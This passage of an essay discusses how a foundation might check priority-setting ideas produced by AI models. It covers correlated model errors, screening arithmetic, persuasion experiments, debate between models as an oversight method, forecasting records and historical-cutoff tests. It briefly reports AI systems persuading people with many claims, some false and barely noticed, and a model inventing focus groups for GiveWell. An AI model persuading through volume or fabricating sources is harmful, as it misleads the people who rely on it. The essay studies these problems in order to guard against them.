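People who search for crucial considerations are biased too. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera list studies in which philosophical judgements varied with people's year of birth, gender, personality and alcohol consumption, and with the order and wording of the questions. Researchers can't ask a philosopher the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, because the philosopher will remember the earlier answers, but they can easily do this with a model. For example, a researcher could combine two stated opinions, five kinds of task and four models into 40 conditions and ask 25 times in each. The resulting 1,000 answers would show how much each factor matters. This makes a model's bias easier to study than a person's, and a user who learns that a conclusion depends on the word "need" can discount that conclusion.

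But rerunning a model reveals only the biases that change with the conditions. If a model gives the same ranking under all 40 conditions, the ranking may be correct, or it may reflect a bias that none of them affected. Trhlik and colleagues' correlation of 0.96 is ambiguous in the same way, although few people would dispute that a life matters more than a debt.

Using different models helps only if their biases differ, and there are several signs that their biases are similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew larger. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they didn't test this, and similar feedback training could have the same effect. Most models also gave similar responses to 150 proposals for US policy. The homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues measured and the tendency towards fashionable choices in the "trendslop"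 study are also signs of similar biases.

A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose m models make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. Averaging their answers reduces the error as much as averaging

m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent models would. If the errors are unrelated (c = 0), ten models count as ten. If c is 0.5, ten models count as about 1.8, and no number of models can ever count as more than two. Measuring c for questions about priorities would require knowing the right answers. A foundation that hears the same advice from ten models therefore can't tell whether it has ten opinions or fewer than two.

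People from different backgrounds have an advantage here. An economist, a Catholic parish volunteer and a Chinese civil servant may each be more biased than a good model, but they probably don't all lean the same way. Macrostrategists have less of this advantage because there are so few of them and they read each other's work.

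## Ways to check a consideration that an AI has produced

Suppose a model gives a foundation 1,000 candidate considerations, of which 5 are sound. A judge, either a person or another model, passes 80% of the sound candidates and 5% of the unsound ones. The judge therefore passes 4 sound candidates and about 50 unsound ones, so about 7% of the candidates that pass are sound.

A second judge with the same pass rates then reads those 54 candidates. If the two judges' errors are independent, the second passes on average 3.2 of the 4 sound candidates (80%) and 2.5 of the 50 unsound ones (5%), so about 56% of the candidates that pass both judges are sound. If the second judge always gives the same verdict as the first, all 54 pass again and the share stays at 7%. Most real pairs of judges fall between these two cases.

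| Unsound candidates that fooled the first judge and also fool the second | Sound candidates left | Unsound candidates left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |
| 100% (identical verdicts) | 4 | 50 | 7% |

A check is therefore most useful when its errors have different causes from those of earlier checks. Extra checks also reject some sound considerations. A third independent judge would raise the share to about 95%, but would leave only about 2.6 of the original 5 sound considerations.

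### Feeling convinced

Most readers first ask whether an argument convinces them, but AI systems have become very good at convincing people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders were AI systems or people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers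 raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

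Listeners hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard true ones.

In the screening example, suppose that a fluent model convinces a reader of 60% of the sound candidates and 50% of the unsound ones. The reader will accept 3 sound candidates and about 498 unsound ones, so only 0.6% of the accepted candidates will be sound, compared with 0.5% of all the candidates.

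Experts reading about their own subject would probably do better than these listeners, who were online volunteers. The AI systems had a smaller advantage with people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 with people who knew less). The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, which a foundation asking for objections wouldn't do. But macrostrategy often takes experts outside their own fields, and training on users' ratings may teach a model to persuade without being told to, as Forethought fears.

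Waiting helps a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A foundation that waits a few months before moving its money avoids acting on a passing enthusiasm. The delay can't show whether the argument was sound, though, because people forget good arguments too.

### Rebuilding the argument by hand

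Readers can check a model's argument by closing the text and rewriting it from memory as a list of premises and a conclusion. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, says there is "a huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and producing one. He is warning authors who approve a model's draft as an expression of their own thoughts, but readers can also agree with an argument without working through it.

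For example, suppose a model argues that a foundation should stop trying to prevent global catastrophes and should work on recovery instead, because "doubling humanity's chance of recovery" would do far more good than halving the chance of a catastrophe. A reader who rebuilds the argument needs a formula. If p is the chance of a catastrophe this century and q is the chance that humanity never recovers from one, then

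chance of permanent loss = p × q.

With p at 2% and q at 10%, the loss is 0.2%. Halving p reduces it to 0.1%. But the chance of recovery is already 90%, so nobody can double it. The strongest sensible reading of the model's claim is that q halves, which also reduces the loss to 0.1%. The two programmes are equally valuable at these numbers, and the choice depends on which is cheaper. The original sentence sounds like a discovery, and its mistake is easy to miss until the reader writes down which quantity doubles.

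Rebuilding an argument also shows whether a difficult passage means anything. A commenter on Daily Nous who had experimented with Claude said that some of its reasoning was hard to follow and that they had no confidence it made sense. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a hard passage would be worth the effort. If two people rebuild the same passage separately and get different arguments, the passage is probably too vague to act on.

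This check is slow, so it should come after quicker ones. Rebuilding 54 candidates at an hour each would take more than a working week. Rebuilding an argument is good for finding missing steps and words that change their meaning halfway through. But a valid argument can have a false premise, and rebuilding it won't reveal that p is really 0.2%.

### Tracing each premise to a source

A historian recently used a document to confirm a model's surprising claim. Mark Humphries, of Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, wanted to know who had drawn an anonymous 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, he gave the question to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a couple of suggestions that turned out to be false leads. The model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot,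 and pointed to a microfilmed diary at Cleveland State University. The handwriting in the diary matched the sketchbook's, and Chabot had written that he made the journey and sketched along the way.

Humphries had never heard of Chabot and first suspected that the model had invented him, according to Qubit's Hungarian report *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). When asked how it had found him, the model cited a single footnote in a 2014 French doctoral thesis on aristocrats who fled the Revolution. A specialist judging by familiarity would have rejected the answer. The diary was a good second check because its contents didn't depend on the model or on what Humphries found plausible.

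The historian Benjamin Breen (2026) writes in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that models do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the data are fully digitised and, above all, where people can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. A search for crucial considerations usually fails the first condition, because it looks for problems that experts haven't identified, and it often fails the last.

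A reader can still sort the premises by what a source could show about each. In the example about recovery, the reader can look up published estimates of p. No data exist on how often humanity recovers from a global collapse, because none has happened, so if a model cites a precise figure for q, the reader should check that source first. The model may have invented it, as one invented focus groups for GiveWell. Whether the loss of future generations is as bad as the deaths of people alive now is a conceptual question, so a citation can only show that some philosopher has defended an answer.

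### Different models, and models that debate

Asking a second model takes much less effort than a trip to the archives, but models resemble each other, so its mistakes are less independent of the first model's. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) points out that all modern models were trained on the web, either directly or through text that other models had written.

Before relying on a second model to check the first, a foundation can estimate how often both miss the same errors. It could take 200 arguments that experts consider sound and have someone plant one error in each. Suppose each model misses 40 of the errors. If their mistakes were independent, the second would miss about 8 of the 40 that the first missed. If it misses 30 of them, the second model adds very little. People can only plant kinds of errors they already know about, so the overlap on unfamiliar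 errors could be larger.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious use of two models, which is to have one defend the consideration and the other attack it in a debate before a judge. They hope the judge, usually a person, won't need to understand the whole subject, because the attacker will point to the weakest step and the judge can look at that step alone. In the recovery example, the question "what exactly doubles?" would be enough for a judge who knew nothing about catastrophes to settle the matter.

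The method works poorly when an argument is too tangled to judge. Suppose an argument has 200 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The attacker may have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to say which step fails, and a judge who examines 10 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge rules against every attacker that can't name the faulty step, long and tangled arguments will win, and training the models to win would encourage them to argue that way. Ruling against every long argument would reject some sound ones. Limiting the length of each turn should help, given how much of the AI systems' persuasiveness came from volume, but an argument that needs 200 steps won't fit.

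Debate also needs a strict judge. If the judge is as lenient as Todd's agents or the model in the Counterexample Game, debate won't remove many unsound candidates. Two copies of one model also won't challenge a premise that both accept. Debate is therefore better at finding a fault in a stated consideration than at noticing a consideration that neither side has raised.

### Forecasting records

A system's past predictions are another kind of evidence, and they don't depend on how its arguments sound. However, they are easy to misread if the system may have seen the answers. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting systems, reports that many of its questions concerned events already under way while developers were collecting training data for the newest models. GPT-5.4's training data, which ran to August 2025, overlapped heavily with the test. Including such questions can substantially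 overstate a model's ability to forecast, so a fair comparison uses only questions that start after each model's training data ends.

Live tournaments avoid this problem because entrants make their predictions before anyone knows the answers. If an AI system wins a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition on the website Metaculus, that is good evidence that it can gather news, weigh it and assign sensible probabilities to events over the next few months. It is weaker evidence that the system has a lasting lead over the other entrants. One of 100 equally skilled entrants would still have to win, so several high finishes are stronger evidence of that than one victory.

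The record applies to premises that resemble the tournament's questions, and some premises can be turned into such questions. If an argument assumes that governments will respond to a serious laboratory accident by tightening the rules, a reader can ask the system how likely that is within a year of the next accident, and a good record makes the answer useful. Whether humanity would recover from a collapse in the 23rd century also has a right answer, but nobody will know it in time to grade the system. For this reason, Forethought puts very long-run forecasts in the same difficult class as conceptual research.

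Forecasting records, like the tests in Shulman's plan, give very little evidence about conceptual questions, such as how much possible future people matter. *WorldReasoner* adds that even for questions about events, accuracy alone doesn't show valid reasoning, since a model can be right from stale or memorised knowledge.

### The historical test

A record of finding considerations that people later recognised as important would be more relevant. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed building one by testing models trained only on old texts, much like the test suggested earlier for macrostrategy. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, he suggests that a model trained on text up to 1989 might reinvent the web or behavioural economics, and one trained on text up to 1600 might reinvent probability theory. Similarly, an experimenter could train a model on text written before 2003, describe someone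 who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, and see whether the model finds Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed.

Evans also suggests measuring how surprising the later idea is to the model, which saves waiting for the idea to appear. The experimenter shows the model a text that states the idea and computes

surprise = −log₂(p),

where p is the probability the model gives to that text. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits of surprise, and 1 in 1,000,000 is about 20. An idea can be worded in many ways, so the figure for one wording understates the chance that the model would express the idea somehow. The measure is still useful for comparing ideas stated at similar length. Levine and colleagues used a version of it on nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, with a model called talkie that they trained on English text from before 1931. Surprise rose for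 events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

Several teams have tried the test on physics. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the results as falling well short of Einstein's kind of discovery. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it never developed the thought, and most of its attempts failed.

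Even that near miss is hard to interpret, because a reader who knows about quanta can pick the one promising sentence out of many failures. Someone in 1900 would have had to choose it without that knowledge. A fair test of the whole search would have judges pick the best ideas first, then compare their choices with what later generations accepted. The experimenter's prompts can also reveal the answer. Hla supplied the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, and that thought experiment is a large part of the discovery.

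A failure by one of these models is weak evidence about what the best current models can do. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens, while Evans estimates that a modern model might need 50 trillion words. Even when shown examples, talkie can write only very simple programs, so it may lack the general ability that a discovery needs. A success would be more informative if the experimenters could rule out that the model had already read the answer.

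### How later text spoils the test

A model may appear to discover an idea that was already in its training text, on a single later page misfiled under 1925. Such leaks are common. The training text for the model talkie was supposed to end in 1930, but it included information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that later text gets in through wrong dates in library records and through introductions or footnotes that editors added to old books. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so they used older, less accurate software. They also used Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, which inevitably influenced its behaviour.

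Evans thinks it is impossible to remove every trace of the future from a model's training text, because the texts people preserve depend on what they later came to care about. An obscure pamphlet that anticipated a famous idea is more likely to survive and be digitized than one that did not. A model trained on old text may therefore be trained on more hints of the later idea than anyone noticed at the time.

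Experimenters can measure part of the leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes questioning models about 2,344 historical events, and a correct answer about an event after the cutoff date suggests that later text leaked in. If a model recalls 5% of later events and produces 2 out of 40 later considerations, leakage alone could explain the result, but it is a much less likely explanation if the model produces 12. Questions about events might never reveal a leaked moral attitude, though. A model that has absorbed some modern concern for animals could conclude that insects matter without knowing any facts from after 1913.

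Asking an ordinary model to pretend that the year is 1900 is much easier than retraining one on old text, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove what the model has learned since. Retraining keeps out later knowledge, at least in principle, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that it can't evaluate a particular existing model, and a foundation wants to know about the model it is using.

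The closest thing to a test of an existing model comes from astronomy. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had systems generate research questions as of four dates, then checked the questions against later papers. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so a system that was only recalling that data should have done worse on questions dated after that. Later papers answered 14.7% of one system's questions from the earlier dates and 16.0% of its questions from the last date. That is encouraging, but the last group had only about 50 questions, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

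Another system, which started from pairs of abstracts in tension, did better on a measure closer to crucial considerations. Later papers refuted a premise in 10% of its questions from the last date, compared with 1% of the first system's questions over all the dates. The researchers note that the model could still have read some early 2024 papers that resolved these conflicts. Even so, macrostrategists could easily try giving a model two sources that disagree.

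Disguising a case is another way to check whether a model is relying on memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a fairly small OpenAI model on pairs of explanations from five episodes, asking which explanation in each pair was the real reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair set Einstein's account of moving bodies against Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time when the names were replaced. Guessing would have scored 50%.

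The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging. Recall may not fully explain the result, because the names also helped on two episodes that the researchers had constructed themselves. The test covered only five episodes and one small model, which is too little to settle how the best models would do, but the method is easy to copy. A reader could restate Bostrom's argument about a company with warehouses instead of a species with galaxies, and check whether the model gives the same verdict.

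### Whether it matters who wrote it

Readers can't run all these checks on everything they read, and many decide what deserves their attention partly by looking at who wrote it. Schwitzgebel defends this habit with the argument, mentioned in the discussion of journals, that the same words deserve more attention if an expert wrote them. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but he thinks that an expert's phrasing reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of, and that approving a model's phrasing afterwards doesn't add them. He therefore wants philosophy journals to reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose every use of language models in writing.

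The argument is weakest where it moves from reading habits to journal policy. Dale Miller, commenting on Daily Nous, agreed that human authorship is useful evidence about an unknown paper on the internet. He thought it mattered much less once a paper had appeared in *Ethics*, since publication there is strong evidence of quality. Another commenter replied that papers vary widely even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than the referees. Both points seem right, which suggests that authorship matters most before review but still matters somewhat afterwards.

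A rule about authorship is also hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky objected that, without a public way to verify who wrote a text, editors would have to rely on pledges and their own suspicions. Matthew Braham had colleagues try to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, and they were right 53% to 66% of the time. Hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so philosophers might do better with philosophy papers.

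*Publishing Robots*, a draft paper by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, defends the opposite policy. They argue that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, so a journal should strongly consider an excellent paper whoever or whatever wrote it. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. The referees accept it before they read his letter explaining what happened. Eva and colleagues expect most readers to agree that the journal should still publish it, which suggests that the process behind a paper doesn't matter in itself. Publishing Bob's paper might mislead a hiring committee about his talent, but they consider that the committee's problem. The editors who banned AI-authored work from *Philosophy & Public Affairs* gave much more weight to identifying talent.

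Eva and colleagues expect AI to be especially good at noticing when authors talk past one another, overlook theoretical possibilities or don't know about relevant work in other fields. Many crucial considerations would involve problems like these, so a ban on AI-written papers could keep some of those considerations out of the places where experts look.

Their case starts with a paper that everyone agrees is excellent, whereas Schwitzgebel's concerns a reader who doesn't yet know whether the text is any good. Someone with 54 candidate considerations to check is in the same position as that reader. Eva and colleagues address this situation with their "Sponsorship Model", in which at least one person must read an AI-written paper, check its citations and vouch for it before a journal will review it. They suggest restrictions such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year, or three sponsors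 for each paper. Philosophers who can sponsor only one paper have a reason to choose carefully among drafts, and in doing so they do part of the screening.

A foundation could adopt the same rule for considerations and let each staff member put forward one a year. The sponsor and the later reviewers would then judge it in turn, and the value of having several judges would depend on their making different mistakes. One referee in the Daily Nous discussion already felt that using AI to write reports more efficiently was becoming standard practice. If the sponsor and all the reviewers ask the same model to assess a consideration, the foundation will have little more than one judge.
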